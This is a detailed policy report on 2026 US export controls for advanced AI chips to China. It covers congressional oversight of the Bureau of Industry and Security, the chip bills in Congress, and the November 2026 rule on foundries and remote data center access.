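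Congress gave the ranking member the same power to demand records as the chairman, so Warren didn't need Scott's agreement. She also didn't have to show that anyone had broken the law. Senators in the minority rarely have this power. An agency can usually ignore their letters unless the majority is willing to issue a subpoena.

The right matters because the public can't see most of these records. The same section requires Commerce to keep license applications, its decisions on them and its advisory opinions confidential unless the Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. If Congress couldn't see them, almost nobody outside the government could check what BIS had been telling companies.

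But Warren might not be able to share what she found. Members can't disclose information that companies submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Republicans held the majority, so she would have needed some of their votes.

Before Kessler was confirmed, Warren asked him to promise prompt answers to such requests, but he wrote only that he would "comply with the requirements of Section 1761(h)", the provision's number in the original act. This was less than she had asked for because the section sets no deadline, and Warren chose the August 7 date herself.

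### What Warren asked for

Warren made six requests in the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published. The first five cover the period since BIS's announcement of May 13, 2025.

1. Warren asked for anything BIS had written to any company about whether it needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to Chinese-headquartered companies or their subsidiaries. This would test the claim in the anonymous May memo that BIS had told a company in writing that it needed no license. One such document would badly damage BIS's position that the requirement had never lapsed. Letters telling companies to apply would support it.
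2. She asked for the same kinds of communication with foundries and packaging companies about chips covered by the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. If BIS had privately told TSMC to keep applying for licenses, the foundry gap was much smaller than it looked from outside.
3. She wanted the license records for those chips, including the number of applications and what BIS decided. BIS had predicted about 375 extra applications a year under the rule. A figure close to that would suggest that foundries still thought they needed licenses, while a figure near zero would suggest they didn't. She also asked about applications "returned without action". BIS can return an application because no license is required, which would amount to telling the company that it was free to ship.
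4. She asked for anything BIS had written to a company or its representative about whether the foundry rule's license requirements remained in effect. This overlaps with the request about foundries, but would also catch answers to chip designers, law firms and lobbyists who had asked about the rule in general terms.
5. She asked for the foundries' quarterly reports and their vetting forms on authorized designers. These would reveal little about what BIS had told anyone. But if a foundry stopped reporting after May 2025, it presumably thought the whole rule had lapsed. The reports might also show an obscure designer ordering suspiciously large quantities.
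6. She asked for every version of the June 17 FAQ, whose file name had originally referred to the foundry rule, and any assessment of how non-enforcement affected that rule's license requirements. A draft could show which reading of the law BIS preferred. An assessment from 2025 would be more damaging, since it would show that BIS had known about the problem for a year and left it alone.

The requests are well aimed, but they cover only written communications. If an official told a company over the phone that it could go ahead, the conversation might not appear in the records even if BIS handed over everything Warren asked for.

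The request for drafts is the one Commerce would have the best case for resisting. The law covers information that BIS "obtained", which plainly includes a foundry's application or report, but BIS wrote the FAQ itself. BIS also wrote its letters to companies, but Congress would have a stronger claim to those. The same section of the law lists licenses and responses to advisory opinion requests as examples of information "submitted or obtained", so Congress evidently didn't mean only papers that arrived from outside, though the list doesn't include drafts.

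BIS tried to keep Entity List records from the public by arguing that the law protected information connected with the work of the committee that maintains the list. A court found that the agency took "too expansive a view" of the phrase, according to WorldECR (2025). Commerce could try to use that ruling against Warren by arguing that it never "obtained" its own internal papers. Warren could reply that the section also states that nothing in it authorizes withholding information from Congress.

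### Whether Commerce complied

There is no public sign that Commerce met the August 7 deadline or complied later, but Warren could have received records that she isn't allowed to describe.

Warren and Gregory Meeks had already used the same provision in December 2025 to demand records about the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, with a deadline of January 12, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026) reports that they had reviewed the first H200 license by March 16, 2026, but that disclosure restrictions prevented them from giving details. Commerce had therefore shown them at least one important document, though perhaps not everything they wanted.

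The restrictions didn't stop Warren and Meeks from announcing that they had seen the license and that it worried them. Warren could presumably have said something similar if BIS had given her its letters to foundries or server companies. Her apparent silence is weak evidence that she received little or nothing.

It wouldn't have been unusual for Commerce to ignore Warren. Tom Cotton told the Wall Street Journal in November that Lutnick and his deputies had spent more than a year ignoring his warnings about companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *Top Republican Senator Says Lutnick Ignored His Warnings on AI Chips Smuggled*). Cotton is a Republican and a committee chairman, so Warren's party may have had little to do with it.

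The law sets no penalty for ignoring a congressional request for records. It lets courts enforce the Commerce Secretary's subpoenas to companies, but gives Congress no similar way to get records from the Secretary. Warren could try suing, though it is unsettled whether an individual member of Congress can enforce such a right in court. Otherwise she would need a committee subpoena, which would require Republican support.

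Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, also had trouble getting records from BIS during the Biden administration. In January 2023, he wrote that BIS had "failed to uphold its legal obligation" to produce documents under the Export Control Reform Act, and he threatened to use "compulsory process", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Failing to Cooperate With Export Control Oversight, Lawmaker Says* (2023). The threat was credible because Republicans had just taken control of the House. Warren could make the same threat if she becomes chair in January.

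On November 11, after the reports about Megaspeed, Warren and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked Commerce, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records on exports of advanced AI chips. Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), covered licensing decisions, investigations and discussions between agencies. Scott later ordered Commerce to preserve its export control letters from January 2025 onward, which would protect many of the documents Warren had requested in July, if they exist.

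On November 19, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published license information about Nvidia's and AMD's chips for China, citing his authority under the same act. The companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, including some for Alibaba and Tencent, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

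The figures cover sales for which the companies had applied for licenses, so they can't show whether anyone supplied Chinese subsidiaries without a license. But Mast's release would make it difficult for Commerce to argue that its licensing records were too sensitive for Warren to read in private.

### The letter on staffing and licensing

In her July 29 letter to Lutnick and Kessler, Warren asked more broadly whether BIS was still doing its ordinary work. The main figures in the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), were:

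| Measure | Earlier years | Most recent |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to process a license application | 38 days (2023) | 62 days (2025) |
| Applications processed per year | About 38,000 (2019–2023 average, implied by Warren's figures) | 30,500 (2025) |
| Additions to the Entity List | 463 (2022) and 465 (2023) | None from October 9, 2025 to the date of the letter |

The slowdown looks real, but Kessler wasn't responsible for all of it. The 30,500 figure comes from BIS's report for fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024, so more than three months of that year fell under Biden. The 62-day average is within the 90 days BIS has to decide an application or refer it to the President. Warren's more serious charge was that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely. If the average includes only finished cases, it leaves those applications out.

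The staffing figure is less informative because it was the whole Commerce Department that lost a fifth of its staff, and Warren had to ask how many people had left BIS. She also cited reports that Kessler was slowing things down by personally reviewing large numbers of license application documents. If so, hiring more licensing officers might not help much.

The inconsistency in her Entity List figures was probably a slip. She had counted four BIS updates in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, and seems to have mistakenly called them four additions to the list in her questions.

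The Entity List freeze probably had more to do with policy than with staffing. Warren cited reports that BIS had refused to add over 100 companies flagged as security risks. In November 2025, BIS had also suspended for a year its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies partly owned by listed ones. The rule could have made it harder for a company like Huawei to order chips through a business it owned abroad. Legis1 tied the suspension to a trade agreement with Beijing and expected the freeze to last at least through the fall.

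In his House testimony two weeks earlier, Kessler had said that BIS was carrying out its mission "more strongly than ever". He could cite large penalties, while Warren could cite slow licensing and an idle Entity List. Both could be right, because BIS can settle with a company over old shipments without answering this month's license applications or offending Beijing by adding to the list.

Warren asked for answers by August 12, including whether the committees that settle licensing disputes and choose companies for the Entity List were still meeting regularly. She didn't invoke her statutory right to records this time. In many of her questions, she asked BIS to explain its decisions, and her legal right to information doesn't clearly cover explanations. Commerce doesn't appear to have answered this letter publicly either.

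### Moolenaar's letter

Moolenaar wrote to Kessler on August 6, the day before Warren's first deadline, and published the letter on August 10. He began by thanking Kessler for the May guidance on Chinese-headquartered buyers, which he called "a critical step" in keeping high-end American chips from the Chinese Communist Party. He also praised the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which he thought had threatened exports of American AI technology to allies (House Select Committee on China).

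Warren blamed Kessler's "mismanagement" for creating the loophole. In her July 29 letter she also criticized BIS for giving G42, an Emirati AI company, license-free access to advanced chips after Emirati investments in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. Moolenaar mentioned none of this. He presented the foundry problem as an unintended side effect of a good decision, which made it easier for Kessler to fix the problem without admitting a mistake.

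Warren and Moolenaar also disagreed about the law. Warren wrote that BIS had removed the license requirement behind the foundry rule, while Moolenaar wrote that the 2025 announcement "created ambiguity" about whether foundries could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks.

McGuire's arguments support Warren's account of what BIS was enforcing, but Moolenaar's wording was more useful for enforcement. A foundry accused of shipping without a license could have quoted Warren, the senior Democrat on the responsible committee, as saying that BIS had stopped requiring one. Moolenaar wrote that much of the industry already thought the requirement was in force, which would have helped the foundry less.

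Moolenaar asked for much less than Warren did, requesting only a staff briefing by August 31 on BIS's plans for the foundry rule and on any diversion it had investigated. A briefing is easier to arrange than a search through fifteen months of records, but staff can choose what to mention. He didn't claim a statutory right to the information, and he probably didn't have one, since his select committee can investigate but has no power over export control legislation.

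He was more specific about how to repair the rule, and offered BIS two ways to do it.

The quicker option was another guidance document like the one of May 31. BIS could have stated in a page that the worldwide license requirement still applied to exports by foundries. It would have been legally odd to enforce one sentence of the regulations against Chinese-headquartered buyers and foundries and ignore it for almost everyone else, but BIS had already accepted most of that inconsistency in May.

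Moolenaar's request had two drawbacks. Guidance would have left the requirement dependent on a Biden rule that the administration had promised to remove. His wording covered only foundries, although the Foundry Due Diligence Rule also applies to separate packaging companies.

The other way was to publish a regulation formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and adding a separate worldwide license requirement for foundries or packaging companies to section 744.23. This would have taken longer, but it would have given the requirement its own legal basis. BIS would have needed to make the two changes together. Deleting the AI Diffusion Rule's license requirement without replacing it would have removed the provision that the foundry presumption depended on, and the one BIS had just cited to stop Blackwell sales to Chinese subsidiaries.

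In her July 17 letter, Warren complained that BIS still hadn't issued its promised replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule and warned of the dangers of going without "an adequate replacement rule", but she didn't say what the rule should contain. In 2025 she had asked Kessler to keep a worldwide requirement that would generally have applied even to a Malaysian university buying Blackwell chips. Moolenaar's proposal would have let the university buy them freely while still requiring TSMC to get a license before shipping AI dies to an unknown Malaysian designer.

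Either policy would have been enough to close the foundry gap. BIS took neither of Moolenaar's routes that summer. In November it took an approach close to the slower one, formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and tightening the foundry presumptions in the same regulation (Bureau of Industry and Security).

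## The bills in Congress and the September dispute over Trump's talks with Xi

Moolenaar had asked BIS to fix the foundry rule, but BIS can withdraw its own guidance at any time. A law would have bound the agency more firmly, and Congress was already considering four bills on chips and China. Only the AI OVERWATCH Act dealt with sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. None of the four seems to require TSMC to get a license before it ships AI dies to an unknown designer in Malaysia.

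| Bill | Main sponsors | Main purpose | Furthest vote as a separate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Bill Huizenga (R) in the House, Tom Cotton (R) in the Senate | Detect smuggled chips | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42–0, March 26, 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Mike Lawler (R) and Jasmine Crockett (D) in the House, David McCormick (R) and Ron Wyden (D) in the Senate | Let BIS control the renting of chips over the internet | Full House, 369–22, January 12, 2026 |
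| AI OVERWATCH Act | Brian Mast (R) in the House, Jim Banks (R) in the Senate | Restrict AI chip sales to China by law | House Foreign Affairs Committee, January 21, 2026 |
| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts (R) and Chuck Schumer (D) in the Senate | Push allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment | House Foreign Affairs Committee, by July 2026 |

Lawmakers had started work on all four bills before the dispute over the May 31 guidance, so the bills did not originate in the senators' June campaign, though the campaign may have helped them advance.

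### Tracking chips

Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with seven cosponsors, including Moolenaar, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The bill would give Commerce 180 days to require that advanced chips carry a security mechanism before export, starting with technology that verifies their location, according to Legis1's summary. Cotton's version would also require exporters to tell the government if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). By December the text apparently allowed a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting.

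Tracking would have done little about the subsidiary gap. If Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary had bought Blackwells for a data center in Malaysia, a tracker would have shown the chips in Malaysia, where the seller said they were going. Tracking would be more useful against a front company that bought servers in Malaysia and then trucked them away. It seems less likely to work on chips made to order, because the front company would supply the design and have no reason to include an accurate tracker.

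The bill advanced in the spring for a reason separate from the June dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the bill had "gained new urgency" from the indictment of Supermicro's co-founder a week before the committee vote.

### Renting chips

The headquarters-based requirement left Chinese companies free to rent time on chips they could not buy. BIS did not regard cloud computing services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Huizenga argued for changing this during the House debate, saying that a buyer barred from purchasing a chip should be barred from renting one too.

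The *Remote Access Security Act*, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports and transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a location other than the item's, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require licenses for such access and penalize violations.

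But the bill wouldn't ban anything until BIS wrote a regulation, and BIS would first have to inform the responsible committees of Congress about the risk, the method and the economic cost. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by FDD's lobbying affiliate, goes too far when it concludes that foreign adversaries could "no longer reach" controlled chips through the cloud, because that would depend on whether BIS used its new power and how well.

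The power would also be wider than some supporters described. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican cosponsor from Washington state, told the House that the definition covered people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But the text under debate read only "a foreign person", so BIS could in principle have applied it to a customer in France.

In the debate, Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, blamed Trump for abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule. Amo said this had left no clear safeguards against adversaries using American chips remotely. His complaint was about renting chips, and nobody in the debate raised the possibility that Chinese subsidiaries might now buy them outright, although the subsidiary gap had been open for eight months.

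Renting is better documented than unlicensed purchases. On September 6, the New York Times reported that Aivres, a California server maker owned by the Chinese company Inspur, had exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) reports that more than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips, and that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. Inspur was on the Entity List, but its American subsidiary was not.

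The Times reviewed thousands of shipping records, so its figures are far more reliable than the anonymous estimate of "hundreds of thousands" of chips in June. But the figures do not show that anyone used the subsidiary gap, because the Chinese customers may have been renting the servers.

The Senate referred the House bill to the Banking Committee, which had not voted on it by December. BIS adopted its own control on remote access in November. By then, the AI OVERWATCH Act included McCormick's language on the subject.

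### The bill that covered subsidiaries

The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would require a license to send a covered chip to any entity that is located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose "ultimate parent company" is headquartered in one. This is close to the requirement BIS wrote in 2023. The bill would also forbid BIS from issuing general licenses, which approve a whole class of sales in advance.

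A law like this would have prevented most of the confusion over subsidiaries. When Kessler told officials in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the requirement for Chinese-owned buyers would have remained in statute, which a press release about a regulation could hardly have changed. BIS could still have failed to enforce the law, but no exporter could have argued that the requirement had disappeared with the Biden rule. House members probably weren't thinking of this problem, since their committee approved the bill more than four months before BIS published its guidance.

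It is less certain that the final law would keep the wording. Banks introduced the Senate bill on April 30, 2026. His summary in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) refers to licenses for chips going "to countries of concern" and doesn't mention parent companies. The summary may just omit that detail. But if the bill covered only shipments to China, it would not apply to the Malaysian subsidiary, and the protection would again depend entirely on BIS.

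The other provisions concern licensed sales to China. The bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern for 18 months, down from two years in an earlier version. Before licensing weaker chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the sales would not reduce American supply, divert "global foundry capacity" or help unauthorized people use chips remotely. According to Faisal, Congress would also have 30 days to block a license.

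The phrase about foundry capacity addresses a different problem from Banks's June 8 letter with Andy Kim. If TSMC uses its limited capacity to make H200s for China, American customers may have to wait longer for their chips. A front company ordering its own dies from TSMC would not need Commerce to certify anything unless someone had already recognized the order as Chinese.

The MATCH Act doesn't close the foundry gap either. It would have Commerce and the State Department work with allies to keep chipmaking equipment from China, and would apply American controls to foreign firms if their governments did not cooperate. The main targets are ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. If the bill worked, Chinese companies would find it harder to make good chips at home, so they would have more reason to try ordering them from TSMC.

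Banks, Kim and Moolenaar do not appear to have turned the foundry request into legislation. They may have thought it unnecessary, since BIS could have answered them with a page of guidance. The request would also have been odd to write into law, at least compared with a ban on selling Blackwells to China, which any member of Congress can explain to voters.

### The defense bill

None of the four bills seemed likely to pass the Senate alone, so their supporters tried to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In mid-July, the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes negotiated by the bill's leaders, included AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, credits their inclusion to several senators led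 by Banks and Warren.

This came five weeks after Banks and Kim wrote to BIS. In his announcement, Banks traced the bill to the administration's January rule on H200 sales and to his own GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have put American buyers of AI chips ahead of Chinese ones. He did not mention subsidiaries or the letter, though the June dispute may have given him and Warren a useful example.

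The package then stalled. On July 14, Democrats voted against starting debate on the Senate defense bill because of its cost and their opposition to the war in Iran. The House passed its own version on July 22, but the Senate put off its bill until after the November elections.

On December 3, Tim Scott endorsed the three chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In June he had dismissed Warren's request for votes on chip bills. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Scott endorsed the measures shortly before opening the hearing with Jensen Huang. The Megaspeed scandal seems much more likely to have changed his mind than anything senators wrote in June.

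As of December 5, Congress had not passed the final defense bill. If the bill omits the measures, they will expire with the current Congress in early January, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The case against the bills

The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a group of trade associations that urged congressional leaders in September to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill. They argued that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology was harmful, because foreign customers would conclude they couldn't trust that technology. Roll Call cites a report that Anthropic was an exception to the industry's lobbying against the bills.

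This objection is serious because a government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia choosing between American and Chinese chips may not want the American ones to report their location, and losing the sale to Huawei would not make the United States safer.

Nvidia then weakened the argument by adopting a similar system. On November 30 it announced that companies outside the United States that buy its chips to rent out computing power would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia would run the system instead of Commerce, but that is unlikely to do much to reassure customers worried about American surveillance. Three days later Huang acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

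Supporters answer that tracking is the administration's own idea. Huizenga and Moolenaar both linked the bill to Trump's AI Action Plan in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, and Huizenga said administration experts and industry had helped with the text.

Another objection was to putting chip provisions in the defense bill. Tiahrt (2026) wanted Congress to pass the bill without provisions that would harm the AI chip industry, as he wrote in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, a column in the conservative outlet Townhall. Lawmakers do get little chance to debate a chip bill inside a huge defense package. But House members had already debated the Remote Access Security Act and passed it by a wide margin, and the Senate had done nothing with it for almost a year.

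The Dutch government objected to the equipment bill on ASML's behalf, and negotiators softened its ban on servicing machines in China to a requirement for US permission. Beijing objected to all three measures within days of their addition to the Senate package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

As of mid-July, the administration had not stated a public position on the three bills. In 2025 it had backed Nvidia's campaign to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defense package. Banks tried to make this year's bill easier to accept by presenting it as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy", but writing the policy into law would also stop Trump from changing it in a deal with China.

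### The September 23 news conference

That possibility worried Democrats when Xi Jinping came to Washington for a state visit in the fourth week of September. On September 23, Schumer, then the Senate minority leader, held a news conference with Warren and Kim. They pressed Republicans to vote on the chip bills and pressed Trump to protect export controls in his talks with Xi.

Schumer said Trump "must draw a hard line" and could act that day to keep advanced AI hardware and software from China. He called Trump the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law rather than leave it to talks that included technology executives, and said Huang should be "nowhere near" the talks.

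Schumer's charge had some basis. The administration had suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in connection with a trade agreement with Beijing, and it had allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to Chinese customers. The H200 sales had so far mattered less than he implied, since Nvidia reported that they brought in less than 1% of its data center revenue in the second quarter. The Biden administration had also let Nvidia sell some chips in China, though that is different from offering to relax controls in a negotiation.

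The fear about Xi's visit was more speculative. Pao's account of the AI talks planned for that month lists cyberattacks, the sharing of threat intelligence and the copying of American models as subjects, but not chip controls. But the officials' agenda wouldn't have stopped Trump from raising chips with Xi.

White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that the same Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" while Biden let critical technologies flow overseas. He said Trump had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". That claim is hard to reconcile with the record, since Biden's officials wrote the 2022 and 2023 chip controls and the AI Diffusion Rule, which Trump's officials dropped. The administration's best evidence of rigor on chips in 2026 was that it still enforced a Biden requirement.

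Republican senators had already partly met the Democrats' demand. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, had agreed to put Cotton's bill in the manager's amendment, and Republican leaders had accepted the others. The Democrats were therefore demanding votes on measures in a defense bill that they had voted in July not to take up. They had separate reasons for that vote, but the vote made it hard to blame Republicans alone for the delay.

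### Subpoenas after the elections

Democrats won control of the Senate in November, so they will decide what the Banking Committee investigates. If Warren becomes chair in January and the committee keeps its current subpoena rules, she will be able to summon Lutnick or Kessler with Democratic votes alone. Kim could chair his subcommittee.

Republicans had already shown that they would use this power against the administration when they authorized a subpoena for Lutnick. On December 3, Scott and Warren both said they were also open to subpoenaing Nvidia's entire board, according to Lotz and Pantazi. The change of control will therefore matter less for the Megaspeed affair, on which the parties largely agree, than for matters that interest Republicans less, such as the drafts of the June 17 FAQ. Warren asked for those drafts in July, and in January she could subpoena them.

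A Democratic majority on the committee could also vote to let Warren disclose companies' confidential information from any records she obtained.

Forcing Commerce to hand them over would still be difficult. The Senate can hold an official in contempt, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. Warren may have more success using the committee's other powers, such as holding up nominees until Commerce cooperates.

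## The November 2026 rule and what the senators obtained

On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the regulation it had promised eighteen months earlier, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The new regulation, another interim final rule, took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it. It formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, required licenses for advanced AI chips going to five more countries, and gave foundries fewer ways to clear orders from unknown designers. It also imposed BIS's first controls on chips in foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

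Because of an executive order, the text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where BIS used to write "Artificial Intelligence", but the chips are the same.

### The end of the worldwide license requirement

BIS removed the worldwide license requirement for the .a chips. According to Morrison Foerster, it also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on AI model weights and several of that rule's license exceptions. BIS kept an exception for manufacturing work and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It needed that reach because the new data center control applies in every country and TSMC makes most of the chips outside the United States.

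BIS made clear that the headquarters-based license requirement still applies. It wrote in the rule's introduction that "at present" exporters need a license to supply any entity whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, and it called the data center control "a logical extension of existing controls". An exporter unsure whether it needs a license to supply a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary can now find the answer in the Federal Register rather than in a page of guidance.

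BIS did not concede that there had ever been a gap. It wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", which is hard to reconcile with its record. Foundries had to comply with the worldwide requirement for more than three months in early 2025, and in May 2026 BIS cited the same paragraph against Chinese-headquartered buyers. BIS probably means that it never penalized anyone under the new parts of the rule, which may well be true. But a company accused of selling Blackwells to a Chinese subsidiary in 2025 could now quote the sentence in its defense.

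### Licenses for five more countries

Sellers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Morrison Foerster says the rule also restores the older license requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

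Under the headquarters-based requirement, a Malaysian company with a hidden owner in Shenzhen could buy Blackwell servers from a distributor without BIS hearing about it, as long as the owner stayed hidden. The distributor now has to apply for a license because the servers are going to Malaysia, whoever the buyer claims to be, and BIS can investigate the buyer's owners before anything ships.

The rule burdens honest buyers. The Malaysian universities and telephone companies that BIS deliberately left unrestricted in 2023 now need licenses for the same chips. On this point the outcome is closer to Warren's position than to Moolenaar's, though only for five countries.

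Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. By December 5, BIS had posted instructions for these reports and warned that the instructions might change. Read literally, the exemption would seem to cover a company like Aivres, which has its head office in California but a Chinese owner. The headquarters-based requirement should still apply to such a buyer through its parent.

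BIS also warned that countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule could face import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system. Cotton had proposed a much gentler approach to Malaysia a year earlier.

### The Malaysian order under the new rule

BIS kept the foundry rule's presumption but reduced the ways of overcoming it. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, published in South Korea's Electronic Times, that a foundry can no longer rely on its own transistor count, or on one from an approved packaging company, if the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent is in one of the five countries or in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. Such a designer must be approved or authorized. According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in Southeast Asia and splitting their designs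 into chips below the usual limit of 30 billion transistors.

The Malaysian design company with supposedly local owners wants 100,000 AI dies of 40 billion transistors each. It could not have overcome the presumption before November either, because its dies are too big. The important change for this company is the license requirement for Malaysia. TSMC has to treat the dies as .a chips, and sending .a chips to Malaysia now requires a license, regardless of which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule BIS meant to enforce. BIS sees the application and can ask who owns the company.

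The amended foundry rule would matter if the company returned with a smaller design, such as one that cut each finished chip to 25 billion transistors and used more chips. Before November 19, an approved packaging company could have confirmed the transistor count, and TSMC could have shipped the chips without a license. Now a confirmed count is no longer enough, and the company would have to win approval from BIS or wait for a license.

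Next, suppose the same owners register their company in the Philippines, which is on none of these lists. TSMC must still presume the 40-billion-transistor dies are AI chips, but the worldwide license requirement no longer exists, and no separate requirement covers the Philippines. If TSMC has no reason to think the owners are Chinese, it apparently needs no license. The 25-billion-transistor version would be easier still, because the packaging route remains open to a Philippine designer.

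The separate worldwide requirement that Moolenaar proposed in August would have covered this order, but BIS's summary of the rule includes no such requirement. BIS has settled the argument over the old requirement in the foundries' favor for every country it did not list.

So the foundry gap is smaller, but it isn't closed. There are at least three ways around the new rule:

- The front company can move. Registering a company in another country is cheap, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list only after someone notices.
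- It can stay in Malaysia and have the chips delivered elsewhere. BIS wrote that the change gives it "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that use factories in others, so it may have meant to cover such orders. But the new license requirement for the five countries depends on where the chips go.
- It can set up in Taiwan or Japan and claim to be an authorized designer. Since BIS extended the deadline in April, a designer that applies for approval by December 31 can keep that status until the end of June 2027.

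None of these would be easy in practice. A new company in Manila that asked TSMC for 100,000 AI dies would attract attention, and BIS now expects foundries to check for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by anyone in Macau or a D:5 country. That check is broader than finding out where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. But the foundry still makes the first judgment, and TSMC misjudged Sophgo even though Sophgo did not hide that it was Chinese.

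### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't buy Blackwell chips could rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

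BIS controlled the chips rather than reversing itself and declaring that renting is an export. Under the new section 744.24, anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule depends on where those customers are based, and the data center can be anywhere. The summary line of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly puts the data centers themselves in arms-embargoed nations. BIS will review applications case by case, so a license is possible.

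"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance, or TPP. This is the same measure of computing power that BIS uses to classify single chips. For a data center, BIS adds the chips' scores together. A chip that only just qualifies for 3A090.a by its score alone has 4,800, so it would take 2,500 of them to reach the threshold:

12,000,000 ÷ 4,800 = 2,500

It takes fewer of the better chips to exceed the threshold. In January, BIS used a ceiling score of 21,000 for a class of chips that includes Nvidia's H200. At that score, it would take 572 chips, or 72 eight-chip servers, to exceed the threshold. Blackwells score higher, so fewer would be needed. The threshold therefore lets a Chinese company rent enough chips for ordinary business or modest research, but not for training a leading model. A batch of 100,000 finished chips from the Malaysian order would have a combined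 score of at least 480 million, forty times the threshold.

BIS counts "linked" data centers together to stop companies from getting around this by renting 500 chips in each of ten places. Data centers are linked if they share resources and balance work over a network as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether theirs are linked and to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese company could presumably still rent from unconnected operators, though training one large model is harder on chips that aren't closely connected.

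The control also applies after chips are delivered. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese firm above the threshold, the operator needs a license for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export.

Operators already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", a threat to cut off their next shipment. BIS may have preferred this to penalties because the case for penalizing an operator that only kept doing what the 2009 opinion allowed looks weak. Morrison Foerster also objects that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center deployments with Chinese customers.

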